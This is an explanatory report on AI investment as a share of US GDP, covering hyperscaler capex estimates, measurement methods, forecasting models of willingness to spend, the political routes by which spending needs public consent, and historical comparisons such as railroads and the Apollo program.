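# Public and political willingness to direct large shares of the economy toward frontier AI development

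## How much of the economy goes to AI now, and whose consent does it need?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, together with the computing capacity that companies use to train and run them. AI investment in the United States is about 2 percent of gross domestic product (GDP, the value of what a country produces in a year) in 2026, and forecasters expect a larger share in 2027. By comparison, American higher education takes about 2.3 percent of GDP, and the defense budget took 2.9 percent in 2025, according to *Ulaganja SAD-a u umjetnu inteligenciju dosegnut će 2% BDP-a*, a Forbes Hrvatska article on an estimate by the research firm TS Lombard.

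Private companies decide how much the United States spends on AI, one project at a time, and Congress has never voted on the total as it votes each year on the defense budget. But the companies still need things that only public bodies can grant, and voters, legislators or regulators might refuse if spending rose high enough. The political limit on AI spending is the level at which they would stop it from growing further, and nobody knows what that level is. Most of the evidence comes from the United States and may not apply to countries that have never devoted as large a share of GDP to AI. TS Lombard estimates that the next-highest spenders, Norway and Saudi Arabia, spend about 0.7 percent of GDP.

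### What the money buys

Capital expenditure, or capex, is what a company spends on long-lived assets such as buildings, chips and power equipment. For AI, the main asset is the data center, a warehouse full of servers with its own cooling and a high-capacity grid connection. Hyperscalers are the few companies that run the largest cloud data centers, mainly Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent), Microsoft, Meta and Oracle.

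In *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026), the Bank of Italy economists Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga divide the industry into three groups. Hardware vendors design and sell the chips, cloud providers install them and rent out computing time, and AI labs train models and sell access to them. Google belongs to all three groups, but OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their hardware, so most of the capital spending behind their models appears in other companies' accounts.

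Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), in *Financing the AI Buildout*, estimates that a typical 200-megawatt campus for training AI costs roughly $8.2 billion: $5.6 billion for computing equipment, $2.2 billion for the building and $0.4 billion for extra power supply. It holds about 1,170 racks of chips and uses as much electricity in a year as 170,000 American households. A campus that draws one gigawatt (GW), about the output of a large nuclear reactor, costs about $41 billion.

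### The totals for 2026 and 2027

The most familiar numbers come from what companies tell their investors. In *Follow the CAPEX*, Fitzgerald (2026) added up four companies' spending guidance for 2026 as of late October: about $220 billion for Amazon, $195 to 205 billion for Google, $170 billion for Microsoft and $135 to 145 billion for Meta. The total was $720 to 740 billion, up from just over $640 billion in the January guidance. For 2027, the companies have said only that spending will rise, using phrases such as "increase significantly". Fitzgerald thinks a trillion dollars is likely.

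TrendForce, a market research firm, follows nine companies: the same four, Oracle, and the Chinese firms ByteDance, Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu. It expects them to spend $957 billion in 2026 and more than $1.5 trillion in 2027, according to Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*.

Both sums cover data centers around the world, and both include spending unrelated to AI. For example, Amazon's capex in the third quarter of 2026 was $78.7 billion, of which $51.1 billion went to its cloud arm and the rest to its other businesses, which include stores and delivery.

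In Goldman Sachs' *Global AI Investment Is Forecast to Exceed $1 Trillion in 2026* (2026), Joseph Briggs and his colleagues estimated AI investment by adjusting a consensus forecast of $794 billion for hyperscaler capex. They subtracted what the hyperscalers spent in 2022, because they attribute nearly all growth since then to AI. They added the AI capex of other companies, including private and foreign ones, and excluded finance leases where they could, because the hardware's owner may already have reported the spending. Then they assigned the spending to countries, mainly by the location of announced projects. Their estimate is $1 trillion worldwide, about $200 billion more than the hyperscaler forecast, and $581 billion in the United States, about $200 billion less than that forecast.

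Briggs concedes that some of these assumptions are hard to verify, and other forecasters estimate a different split between countries. TS Lombard puts the American share of the world total above 80 percent, while Goldman's figures imply 58 percent. But TS Lombard's world total of $800 billion is smaller than Goldman's, so their estimates for the United States are fairly close in dollars.

In November, Goldman published a forecast on a different basis. The bank expects AI spending to reach an annual rate of more than $900 billion by the end of 2026 and $1.4 trillion by the end of 2027, according to *AI to stay dominant force behind US business investment in 2027* (Reuters, 2026). Van Nieuwerburgh projects 183 GW of new American data centers by 2032, with more to follow, and a cost of about $10.3 trillion over 2025 to 2032. His figure is the cost of finishing a pipeline of projects, and much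 of that money still has to be raised.

Forecasts of this kind have tended to be too low. Goldman Sachs noted in late 2025 that at the start of both 2024 and 2025, analysts expected capex to grow by roughly 20 percent, and that in both years it grew by more than 50 percent.

### Measuring the share of GDP

Company accounts are one way to estimate the AI share of GDP, meaning yearly AI investment divided by yearly output. National statistics are another. Juniewicz (2026), in *The AI boom has doubled computing infrastructure's share of US GDP*, set out the method that the research group Epoch AI uses:

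1. Take private investment in computers and peripheral equipment, which the Bureau of Economic Analysis publishes every quarter. Extend the 2015–2022 trend in its share of GDP to the present, and count only the spending above that trend as AI.
2. Add spending on data center construction, from the Census Bureau's survey.
3. Add networking equipment. The official series mixes it with ordinary telecom gear, so Epoch AI works from the revenue and market share of one switch maker, Arista. This gives a world market of about $36 billion a year in late 2025, of which Epoch assigns 70 percent to the United States. Nvidia's InfiniBand switches, a rival technology, come on top.
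4. Divide the sum by GDP for the same quarter.

In symbols, the AI share is (C − tY + D + N) ÷ Y, where C is computer investment, t its trend share of GDP, D data center construction, N networking equipment and Y GDP. For the first quarter of 2026 the answer was about 0.8 percent. All computing infrastructure, AI or not, came to about 1.5 percent, double its average before the boom. (Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, an overview page, has 1.4 percent.)

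That 0.8 percent is less than half of Goldman's figure for 2026 as a whole. Timing explains part of the gap, since Fitzgerald's numbers imply that the four companies spent about $130 billion in the first quarter and over $210 billion in the third. Carpinelli and colleagues warn that official statistics may also miss some of the hardware by recording AI servers as inputs that a business uses up rather than as long-lived equipment. The Federal Reserve economists Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026) point out in *The AI Buildout and the Economy* that the trend method becomes less reliable over time, because each year it gets harder to say what computer spending would have been without AI. Still, Goldman checked its own estimate against government data and again got just under $600 billion for 2026, so some of the disagreement remains unexplained.

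A broad estimate from the economics newsletter Apricitas counts data centers, computers and all software. Most of that total is software, much of which American companies would have written anyway.

| Estimate | What it counts | Share of US GDP |
|---|---|---|
| Juniewicz | Private US investment in data centers, networking and above-trend computers | 0.8% (first quarter of 2026) |
| Goldman Sachs, August | AI capex located in the United States | 1.8% (2026), 2.5% (2027), 2.8% (2028) |
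| Apricitas | Data centers, computers and all software | 3.5% (early 2026) |
| Van Nieuwerburgh | Computing equipment, buildings and power for the projected buildout | 3.6% (yearly average, 2025–2032) |
| Goldman Sachs, November, in Reuters | AI hardware and intellectual property | nearly 4% (pace at the end of 2027) |

Goldman's two rows measure different things, so they don't show a jump from 2.5 to 4 percent. The November forecast includes intellectual property, which covers software, and it gives the pace at the end of the year, which is well above the year's average in a fast-growing series.

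These percentages include imported equipment, so they overstate AI's share of what Americans produce. GDP adds up consumption, investment, government spending and exports, then subtracts imports. When an American company imports a $4 million rack of chips, investment and imports both rise by $4 million, and GDP does not change. The full $4 million still counts in the ratio of AI investment to GDP. The effect is large because most of the servers come from abroad. Carpinelli and colleagues calculate that in the first quarter of 2025, technology investment added more than 1 percentage point to US growth before subtracting imports and almost 0.3 points afterwards. A good part of the income from the boom therefore goes to Taiwan, Mexico and Malaysia, which weakens the economic case for it at home.

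### How much of it serves frontier AI

Frontier labs probably used less than half of the world's AI computing power, at least until recently. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that at the end of 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used 20 to 30 percent of the world's working AI computing power, and the labs inside Google and Meta used roughly another 15 percent. The rest likely runs smaller developers' models, image and video generators, and the recommender systems that pick posts and ads on social media. The margins of error are wide. For example, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that Google DeepMind uses the equivalent of 1.0 to 2.5 million Nvidia H100 chips.

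AI labs split their computing power between serving users and research. OpenAI divided it about evenly in 2025. Most research computing goes to experiments. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research in 2024, of which about $500 million went to the final runs that produced released models. Final runs took 23 percent of research computing spending at MiniMax and 12 percent at Z.ai, two much smaller Chinese companies.

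Anthropic's spending leans further toward research. The company spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. At most 27 percent of this went to serving paying customers, while an estimated 66 percent or more went to training, research and internal use. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* puts the bill for the third quarter alone at nearly $10 billion.

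If the five labs used 40 percent of the world's AI computing power and put half of that into research, then about a fifth of all capacity went to developing new frontier models at the end of 2025, and final training runs took perhaps 2 percent. These are only order-of-magnitude estimates, because the inputs come from different companies and different years. The frontier share is also growing. In an illustration by Epoch, two labs that start with 20 percent of the world's computing power and expand it a third faster than the world total grows would hold about 80 percent within five years.

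The split may not matter much for most political purposes. A zoning board considers the same building and electrical load whether the chips train a model or rank videos, and a company can move chips from one use to the other without asking permission. The split would matter for a bill to spend public money on frontier AI, because the bill's sponsors would have to say what the money was for.

### Where private spending needs public consent

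In practice, a data center first needs consent for its land and power. A local government usually decides whether a site may hold one, and a utility connects it under rules that state and federal regulators oversee. In Van Nieuwerburgh's 200-megawatt campus, the extra power supply accounts for only 5 percent of the cost, but the other 95 percent is useless without it, so officials have far more leverage than that share suggests. CNA's *Financing of historic AI buildout raises systemic risks in US, researcher says* notes that some localities have grown reluctant to host data centers. A town or state can even impose a moratorium, which temporarily halts new applications, permits or grid connections. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* reports that in June 2026 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission ordered six regional grid operators to justify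 or reform their rules for connecting large users. Much of the argument is over whether the data center or the utility's other customers should pay for the new lines. Anthropic promised in February to pay for all the grid upgrades that its data centers need, but it is still working out what to do about the capacity it leases in existing data centers.

Public money is a second route. Some already reaches the supply chain through the CHIPS Act, which subsidized several American chip plants that have started production. A backstop would be a much larger commitment. The government would promise to cover losses or repay loans if a private borrower could not pay.

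Financial regulation matters more now that hyperscalers' capital spending exceeds their cash from operations. The companies have turned to leases, private loans and special-purpose vehicles, which are separate entities that own a data center and borrow against it. Regulators influence how much of this debt banks and insurers can hold and how much the borrowers must disclose. Van Nieuwerburgh told reporters that these vehicles' opacity somewhat reminded him of the subprime mortgage crisis, and a regulator who agreed could make the borrowing more expensive without taking a position on AI. The Federal Reserve could do the same by raising interest rates, and its officials are considering whether the construction boom is adding to inflation.

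Finally, a government can tax spending on AI or claim part of the returns. The United States currently exempts computers and their parts from the tariffs it charges on many other imports, but an administration could end that exemption. By Apricitas's count, nearly $42 billion of this equipment entered tariff-free in November 2025, more than 16 percent of all goods imports that month. If all the computing equipment in the 200-megawatt campus came from abroad, a 10 percent tariff on it would raise the cost of the campus by about 7 percent. An ownership claim, such as a demand for shares in an AI company, would reduce investors' expected returns without raising construction costs.

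### Tolerance and active support

These routes differ in what happens when a government does nothing. A backstop requires Congress to act, but the spending goes ahead if Congress leaves taxes and private loans alone. Permits fall in between because a developer needs approval, but often from a board or utility that applies existing rules, and seldom from voters.

A society can tolerate spending that its voters would reject. Two percent of US GDP is about $640 billion, or nearly $5,000 per household. Companies are spending about that much in 2026 without a public vote, but a ballot measure to raise the same sum in taxes and give it to data center builders would very likely fail.

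People tolerate AI investment more easily because its costs are hard to see. Axios' *Quantifying the AI boom crowding-out effect* (2026) cites Goldman economists who found that AI investment displaces other technology spending and construction and raises companies' borrowing costs, though by less than one might expect. McKinsey's *The AI boom hasn't revived US investment (yet)* reports that US data center investment tripled in the three years after ChatGPT came out, while total productive investment stayed flat as a share of GDP, so other investment's share fell. But a firm that paid a little more for its loan, or a builder whose office block never went ahead, has no particular reason to blame a data center. People are more likely to blame data centers for their electricity bills.

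Evidence about whether the public tolerates AI spending is weak evidence about whether it would actively support it, and vice versa. People show tolerance when they let permits pass unopposed or restrictive bills die in committee. They show active support when they agree to give something up, for example in an appropriation or in a survey that names a price. A poll in which most people call AI development too fast suggests that they would not vote to fund more of it. It is much weaker evidence about whether they would block it, because campaigning against a project takes far more time and money than answering a poll. Private AI spending has reached 2 percent of GDP without a national veto, but this does not show that taxpayers would contribute even a tenth of that, and nobody has yet seen how the public would react if private spending reached 4 percent.

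## What do forecasts of AI progress assume about willingness to spend?

Much of AI's progress has come from using more computing power, so forecasters have to guess how much developers will spend on it. They use "willingness to spend" to mean the most that a company or country would pay for AI, usually given as a fraction of GDP. They have mostly estimated it from company budgets or economic theory, and have rarely asked what voters or regulators would allow.

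### Cotra's cap on a single training run

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra of the foundation Open Philanthropy forecast when a developer could first afford to train transformative AI, meaning, in one common definition, AI that raises world output by more than 15 percent in a year. People call her method "biological anchors" because she used biology to estimate how much computation the training would need. One anchor was the computation in a human lifetime, and another was the computation in the whole of evolution. In her model, a developer can afford the training run in year t once

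S(t) × P(t) ≥ R(t),

where S is what the developer would spend on the run, P is the computation that a dollar buys and R is the computation that the run needs. Better chips raise P, and better algorithms lower R.

Cotra assumed that the most expensive training run would cost $1 billion in 2025 and that the cost would then double about every two years. Hadshar, in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, quotes her reasoning, which works backwards from 2040. In 2019 the largest AI companies each held more than $50 billion in cash and had market values close to $1 trillion. Cotra thought such a company might borrow 10 to 50 percent of its market value for a project as promising as transformative AI, and guessed that by 2040 one company could spend hundreds of billions of dollars on it. The whole project, including salaries, data and smaller experiments, might cost 2 to 10 times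 as much as the computing for the final run, so she settled on about $100 billion for that run. To grow from $1 billion to $100 billion in 15 years, the cost has to double every 2.3 years. Cotra rounded this to two, and Hadshar's comparison uses 2.5.

Spending on a single AI training run can't grow faster than the economy forever, so Cotra capped it at 1 percent of the GDP of the largest national economy. She based the cap on the Manhattan Project, which cost about 1.7 percent of one year's GDP over five years, and the Apollo program, which cost about 3.6 percent over its four peak years. If the cost of a training run doubled every two years, it would reach the cap in the early 2040s.

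Cotra's cap allows for far more spending than the Manhattan and Apollo projects behind it, because their figures cover whole projects and her cap covers only the computing for one training run. By her ratio, a project with a run at the cap would cost 2 to 10 percent of GDP in total. Apollo averaged about 0.9 percent of GDP a year at its peak.

A cap of 1 percent of US GDP is now about $320 billion. Poleg's *The price of the frontier*, which charts Epoch AI's cost estimates, puts the most expensive training run up to July 2026 in the hundreds of millions of dollars, so the cap is still several hundred times higher. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, Anthropic's total spending on computing and infrastructure has grown from $433 million in 2023 to an annual rate of nearly $40 billion, which is still only about an eighth of the cap. But total AI investment in the United States is already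 1.8 percent of GDP, by Goldman Sachs' August estimate.

A single run costs much less than total spending partly because it uses the hardware for only a few months. If chips last four years and a run takes three months, the run uses up a sixteenth of their value. On those assumptions, a $320 billion run would need about $5 trillion of hardware, or 16 percent of US GDP. Voters would notice the data centers long before a single run reached Cotra's cap, so total spending matters much more politically than the cost of the largest run.

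### What the 2022 tournament expected

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT). Its 169 participants included 80 superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of prediction. Just over 30 of the superforecasters forecast how much developers would spend on computing for the largest AI experiment by the end of 2024, 2030 and 2050. Their median was $35 million for 2024 and about $300 million for 2050, which implies that spending would double only every 8.4 years.

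Many of these forecasters took the cost of existing models and multiplied it by a modest factor. Some argued that training costs had stayed near $10 million for several years, that developers were running out of data, or that Meta and Google were cutting their budgets. Those with higher forecasts reasoned more like Cotra, starting from what companies could afford and what megaprojects had cost.

The choice of input changes the forecast a great deal. With Cotra's own inputs, her model gives a 46 percent chance that the computation for transformative AI is affordable by 2050. When Hadshar put in the superforecasters' medians for spending, chip prices and algorithms, the chance fell to about 20 percent, and the implied median date moved from 2050 to about 2090. Slower growth in spending contributed more to this difference than any other input. (The superforecasters probably didn't accept the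 rest of Cotra's model. Asked directly, they gave transformative AI a 3.75 percent chance by 2070, and the model with their inputs gives 35 percent.)

The superforecasters' spending forecasts were much too low. Poleg finds that the cost of the largest training run has grown roughly tenfold since GPT-4 in 2023, which means GPT-4 had already cost tens of millions. Costs therefore reached the superforecasters' range for 2050 more than twenty years early.

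Cotra's $1 billion for 2025 looks too high, but by a smaller factor. In 2022, after technology stocks fell, she said a billion-dollar run by 2025 had become a little less likely. An older Epoch AI projection has the largest runs passing $1 billion by 2027 if costs keep rising on trend. Her error may be smaller still, because public estimates cover only some models, while she was forecasting the most expensive run of any kind and expected it to be an unreleased model. She was too cautious about growth, since a tenfold rise in about three years is roughly one doubling a year, twice the pace she assumed for the years after 2025.

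### GATE, a model with one household and no voters

Economists can also ask how much a society ought to spend. Epoch AI built the Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, described in *GATE* (2025), to study this question. In the model, spending on chips and research increases the supply of computing power. More computing power lets AI do more of the world's work, which raises output, and the economy can then invest part of the extra output in more chips.

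An imaginary social planner decides how to split each year's output between consumption, chips, research on hardware and software, and ordinary capital such as factories. The planner picks the path that maximizes

∫ e^(−(β − g)t) × (c(t)^(1−η) − 1) ÷ (1 − η) dt.

Here c(t) is consumption per person at time t, β is the rate at which people discount the future, g is population growth, and η sets how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. Spending a dollar on chips leaves a dollar less to consume today but more to consume later, when AI does more of the work. The planner keeps moving money into AI until the later gain no longer outweighs the present loss. Building too fast carries a penalty, because each unit of capital costs more when more is added in a year.

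Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), the post announcing the model, reports that the model's default settings immediately put 20 percent of world output, nearly $20 trillion a year, into AI. The post gives this as an example of an unrealistic prediction. *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) puts the figure at $25 trillion for 2025, or 24 percent of world output. It explains that the world pays workers about $50 trillion a year, so AI that could do all of this work would justify huge spending to get it sooner.

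To bring the figure down, they first assumed that AI developers capture only a small part of the benefits of their research, but this barely changed modeled investment in 2025. When they also assumed that investors see a 50 percent chance that AI will never be able to do more than 30 percent of tasks, modeled investment fell to about 15 percent of world output. Goldman Sachs estimates actual AI investment in 2026 at 0.9 percent of world GDP.

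Potlogea and Ho say the gap between 15 percent and 0.9 percent could reflect expected regulation and punitive taxes, the unknown cost of automating physical work, investors' caution or errors in the model itself. They can't tell which matters most, so the model can't be used to attribute the gap to politics.

The planner acts for a single representative household, which does all the work and receives all the output. When AI replaces a worker, the household loses a wage and gains the income from the machine. In an actual country, that income often goes to someone other than the displaced worker, who can vote. *GATE* has a setting in which displaced workers can't find other tasks, but this only slows production. Users can also simulate a tax on hardware or a cap on large training runs, but *GATE* doesn't model whether a government would adopt either one.

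### What companies' own spending implies

GATE's planner would spend far more than companies do. In *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper, the finance researchers Wachter and Wachter (2026) instead assume that companies are spending a sensible amount, and work out what those companies must believe about AI.

In 2022 Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle together had capex of $155 billion. Wachter and Wachter assume that AI hardware loses a quarter of its value each year, so $155 billion would just maintain a stock worth $620 billion. From 2024 to 2027 they put the five companies' capex at $2,452 billion in total, partly from forecasts. In their model, if the productivity of AI capital and everything that goes with it rises by a factor m, companies want m times as much capital. They have to buy the additional stock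 and also replace what wears out over the four years, so

2,452 = 620 × (0.25 + (m − 1) + 0.75m).

This gives m ≈ 2.7. Unless the AI sector has become about 2.7 times as productive, the investment loses money.

The result describes what managers believe, and they may be wrong. Wachter and Wachter name a bubble as one possibility. Another is a race in which every company builds as if it will win most of the market, so together they build too much. To allow for such a race, Wachter and Wachter repeated the calculation for each company as if it would be the only survivor, and the factor ranged from 2.0 for Amazon to 6.1 for Oracle.

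Wachter and Wachter assume two successive 50 percent chances of another jump of the same size after 2027. AI then produces between 8 and 39 percent of the economy's output by 2030, depending on how many jumps occur. In the simplest version of the model, where companies can build without delay, a jump in 2029 raises that year's investment to about $5.8 trillion, or roughly a sixth of US GDP. They add delays to get a smoother path, but they still assume that wages and financing adjust without friction. The model therefore leaves out the possibility that lenders run short of money or counties refuse permits.

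Politics affects their estimate indirectly. A company that expects moratoriums or a special tax on its profits will invest less than its view of the technology would justify. If managers already fear such measures, they may believe the jump will be bigger than 2.7. The estimate doesn't show whether managers doubt AI or expect political obstacles such as zoning denials.

### How fast the share could rise

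None of these models makes it obvious how soon AI spending could reach a level that voters have never had to consider. Simple arithmetic helps. If AI investment grows at rate a and nominal GDP at rate y, the AI share of GDP after n years is

s(n) = s(0) × ((1 + a) ÷ (1 + y))^n.

Take the 1.8 percent of US GDP that Goldman Sachs estimated for 2026 and let nominal GDP grow 5 percent a year.

| Yearly growth in AI investment | Share in 2028 | Share in 2031 | First year above 5% | First year above 10% |
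|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3.7% | 10.7% | 2029 | 2031 |
| 25% | 2.6% | 4.3% | 2032 | 2036 |
| 12% | 2.0% | 2.5% | 2042 | 2053 |

At 50 percent annual growth, the share passes 5 percent within one presidential term and 10 percent two years later. At 12 percent annual growth, it takes about 16 years to reach 5 percent.

Both rates come close to current forecasts. Goldman's strategists expect growth in hyperscaler capex to slow from about 100 percent in 2026 to 54 percent in 2027 and 12 percent in 2028, according to the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan. If all American AI investment followed the same path, it would reach 2.6 percent of GDP in 2027 and 2.8 percent in 2028, very close to Goldman's separate forecast of that share. If investment then kept growing at 12 percent a year, it would not pass 5 percent of GDP until 2037. Whether AI spending tests a political limit this decade therefore depends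 mostly on whether growth slows in 2028 as forecast. Analysts' forecasts for 2024 and 2025 were much too low, as the first section noted.

The choice of measure matters too. *AI to stay dominant force behind US business investment in 2027* uses a broader measure, which is nearly 4 percent of GDP at the end of 2027. With growth of 50 percent a year, that share would pass 5 percent during 2028.

A slowdown could have causes other than politics. The *Goldman Sachs* article on the Greek business site newmoney lists shortages of power, skilled workers and memory chips among the possible constraints, and the companies also depend increasingly on outside financing. GDP statistics would not show whether a slowdown came from a shortage of memory chips or a wave of refused permits.

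Faster economic growth would allow more AI spending at the same share of GDP. If AI raised nominal GDP growth to 10 percent a year, investment growing 50 percent a year would pass 5 percent of GDP in 2030 instead of 2029. At that GDP growth rate, investment growing only 12 percent a year would take more than 50 years to reach 5 percent of GDP.

### What happens to training if the share stops rising

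Suppose that voters or regulators did hold the AI share of GDP at some level. The computation in the largest training run is

C = Y × s × f × p,

where Y is GDP, s is the AI share, f is the largest run's cost as a fraction of AI investment, and p is the computation that a dollar buys. The growth factor of C is the product of the growth factors of the other four. A political limit fixes s and leaves the rest free.

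Epoch AI estimates that the computation used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. For p, Cotra assumed that the price of computation halves every 2.5 years, while the XPT superforecasters' medians imply that it halves every 4.1 years. In the table below, f is fixed and GDP grows 5 percent a year.

| Case | Yearly growth in the largest run | Time for a tenfold increase |
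|---|---|---|
| Trend since 2020 | 5× | 1.4 years |
| AI investment grows 50% a year, price halves every 2.5 years | 2.0× | 3.4 years |
| Share fixed, price halves every 2.5 years | 1.4× | 7 years |
| Share fixed, price halves every 4.1 years | 1.2× | 11 years |

With a fixed share, the largest run would grow by 24 to 39 percent a year instead of 400 percent. That range may be slightly high, since the 5 percent growth in GDP includes inflation. Prices might also fall more slowly under a limit, because hardware progress in *GATE* depends on spending on hardware research, and chip companies would have less reason to fund it if their market had stopped growing.

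The limit might not affect training for a while, because f is so small. A $500 million training run costs less than 0.1 percent of one year's American AI investment. Developers could increase f tenfold without increasing the total by taking chips away from experiments, customers or recommender systems. But that would sustain fivefold growth for less than two years, and a hundredfold increase would sustain it for less than four.

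Fivefold growth in training computation may end even without a political limit. Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth since 2018 to longer training runs, and growth could slow after 2027 if developers stop lengthening them.

### Whether a slowdown would make AI safer

People who worry about advanced AI can see a spending limit as a way to gain time. Since 2020, the size of the largest training run has grown tenfold every 17 months. If spending were held to a fixed share of the economy, the same growth could eventually take seven years or more. Safety researchers would have longer to study each generation of models before the next arrived, and legislators would have longer to write rules. A spending limit also doesn't require agreement on which models are dangerous.

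But a limit that came from anger about electricity bills would not be designed for safety. It would cover data centers of every kind and let companies choose which work to drop. A developer short of computing power might cut safety research before it cut its next model.

The main objection is that better algorithms can replace chips. Hadshar cites a 2022 Epoch AI estimate that the computation needed for a given result had been halving every nine months. If the computation used in the largest training run also grew by 39 percent a year, training would become about 3.5 times as effective each year, and a tenfold gain would take under two years. With Cotra's slower halving times of 2 to 3.5 years, it would take about 3.5 to 4.5 years. Either delay is much shorter than it would be with growth in computation alone.

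A spending limit would probably slow improvements in algorithms too, because researchers find better algorithms by running experiments, which already use most of the labs' research computing. How much a limit would slow them depends on whether AI can take over the research. Potlogea and Ho note that some AI researchers expect a "software intelligence explosion", in which AI systems improve themselves without needing many more chips. If those researchers are right, a spending limit would offer little protection once the process had started.

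Development could also move abroad. Goldman Sachs's estimates imply that countries other than the United States spend about 0.5 percent of their combined GDP on AI. If spending equal to 1 percent of US GDP moved to them, their average share would rise to about 0.9 percent, half the current US share. This would not strain their economies as a whole, though a few countries might receive most of the money.

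The effect on safety would depend on who moves. If American towns refuse permits, an American company can train the same model in a data center overseas while its staff and legal obligations remain in the United States. The refusals would then do little except change the data center's location. A tax on the company's AI spending, or stricter lending rules, would be harder to avoid by changing sites.

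A limit on American companies would not bind foreign rivals. Denain and Wu point out that a competitor who learns what works at the frontier could copy the results for a fraction of the original cost. Their evidence that followers spend less on experiments is inconclusive because it covers only three companies. But if copying is cheap, a limit in one country would shrink that country's lead faster than it slowed AI progress worldwide.

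Ending a limit also carries a risk. Algorithms and chips would keep improving while the share stayed fixed. If a government lifted the limit in an emergency, perhaps for a national project of the kind whose size Epoch AI has estimated, developers could use several years of improvements at once, and the jump between two generations of models could be larger than it would have been without the limit. A spending limit that lasted would probably delay the largest training runs by some years, but a limit that one country adopted and later dropped might give safety researchers less warning than steady growth would.

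## What large shares of the economy have countries accepted before?

The United States has several times put a larger share of its output into one purpose than the roughly 2 percent that now goes to AI. Railroads took more than twice that share in the early 1870s, and the Second World War took about twenty times as much. But the Manhattan Project and the Apollo moon program, the two research projects that people most often compare with AI, each peaked at about 0.4 percent of GDP, far less than companies already spend on AI.

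| Case | Peak yearly share of US GDP | How long it lasted | Who paid | What the public thought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Railroads | 5–6% (early 1870s) | Several booms, 1860s to 1890s | Investors, with help from public land | Wanted the lines, came to resent the companies |
| Second World War | About 37% (1944) | About four years | Taxpayers and bond buyers | Broad support |
| Manhattan Project | 0.4% | Five years | Taxpayers | Didn't know about it |
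| Interstate highways | About 0.4% (mid-1960s) | Decades from 1956 | Drivers, through fuel taxes | Broad support, with revolts in some cities |
| Apollo | 0.4% (1966) | About 12 years | Taxpayers | Mostly thought it not worth the cost |
| Telecom boom | 1.2% (2000) | About five years | Investors | Paid little attention until the crash |
| Covid-19 response | Nearly 4% | Mostly 2020 | Workers and businesses that lost income | Many cut back unprompted, but closures became divisive |

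### Why the published shares disagree

*I won a Pulitzer for explaining the Great Depression*, by the historian Ahamed (2026), puts peak railroad spending at $400 million a year, or nearly 5 percent of GDP. Other writers give 6 percent. The difference comes mainly from the choice of year. Railroads spent about $420 million on track and equipment in 1871, or 5.9 percent of a national product of about $7.1 billion. In 1872 they spent $379 million, or 4.6 percent of $8.2 billion. Economic historians interpolated many of these yearly figures between better-documented years, so neither peak is precise. The average for the 1870s and 1880s, about 2.5 percent, is more reliable and closer to AI's present share.

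Estimates of the Manhattan Project's cost range from 0.4 to 1.7 percent of US GDP. The Congressional Research Service's 2009 report *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* gives 0.4 percent for the year of highest spending and a total cost of $2.2 billion over five years. Dividing that total by 1945 GDP gives about 0.9 percent, which some comparisons set beside single-year figures for other projects. The 1.7 percent that Ajeya Cotra used for her cap on AI training costs also covers all five years, but seems to be based on a smaller GDP, such as the $129 billion of 1941.

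Cotra's figure for Apollo, which works out to 0.9 percent of GDP a year, looks too high. According to the Congressional Research Service, Apollo received $3.0 billion of NASA's $4.5 billion in its peak year, so even the whole agency's funding was about 0.6 percent of GDP, though some estimates for NASA reach 0.7 percent.

Some sources also put interstate highway spending at 2 percent of GDP in 1964. That figure probably includes road spending by every level of government, since the interstate program itself cost roughly $3 billion a year, or 0.4 percent of GDP.

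Ahamed says that investment in information technology, which includes far more than fiber-optic cable, rose from 3 percent of GDP in 1995 to nearly 5 percent at the peak of the telecom boom. Telecom companies alone spent about $120 billion in 2000, or 1.2 percent of GDP. AI investment has already passed that share, but the broadest current measure, which includes all software, was still below the earlier peak in early 2026, at 3.5 percent.

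### Railroads and telecom: investors paid

Congress helped the railroads mostly with land. Between 1850 and 1871 it granted them roughly 130 million acres, usually in alternating squares along the route. A railroad could sell its squares to settlers or borrow against them, and the government kept the squares in between, expecting the new line to make them more valuable. This let Congress support construction without raising taxes. Congress stopped making the grants in 1871, after voters objected to how much land had been given away.

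Investors provided nearly all the money for the railroads. Ulmer (1954) found in *The Flow of Money Capital* that in the 1880s railroads raised about 50 percent of their funds from bonds, 40 percent from shares and only 2 percent from retained profits. Ahamed says bonds paid for more than three-quarters of the construction boom. By either estimate, the railroads depended far more on outside money than the hyperscalers did in the first years of the AI boom.

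This dependence limited railroad spending. Jay Cooke, the country's best-known banker, had promised to raise $100 million for a line from Lake Superior to the Pacific. By the start of 1873 he had raised $14 million, and he began lending the railroad his depositors' money. Big European investors such as the Rothschilds would back American railroad bonds only with a guarantee from the US government, which Ahamed thinks Congress would never have approved. Cooke's bank closed on September 18, 1873. The New York Stock Exchange suspended trading for ten days, and within two years a third of the country's railroad bonds had stopped paying interest. By 1875 railroads were spending a quarter of what they had spent in 1871.

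The damage spread widely because so much of the economy depended on construction. Around 1870, about 10 percent of workers outside farming were helping to expand the network, and related construction used about half of the metal industry's output, according to a history page from Virginia Tech.

The political reaction was mostly about the railroads' prices and power. Farmers organized in a movement called the Grange, and in the early 1870s Illinois, Iowa, Minnesota and Wisconsin passed laws regulating what railroads or grain warehouses could charge. The Supreme Court upheld such laws in 1877. Railroad workers struck across much of the country that year after wage cuts, and in 1887 Congress created a federal commission to oversee rates. None of these laws capped railroad investment, and construction boomed again in the early 1880s. Investors had stopped the first boom before legislators tried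 to, though regulation made future profits less certain and may have discouraged some building.

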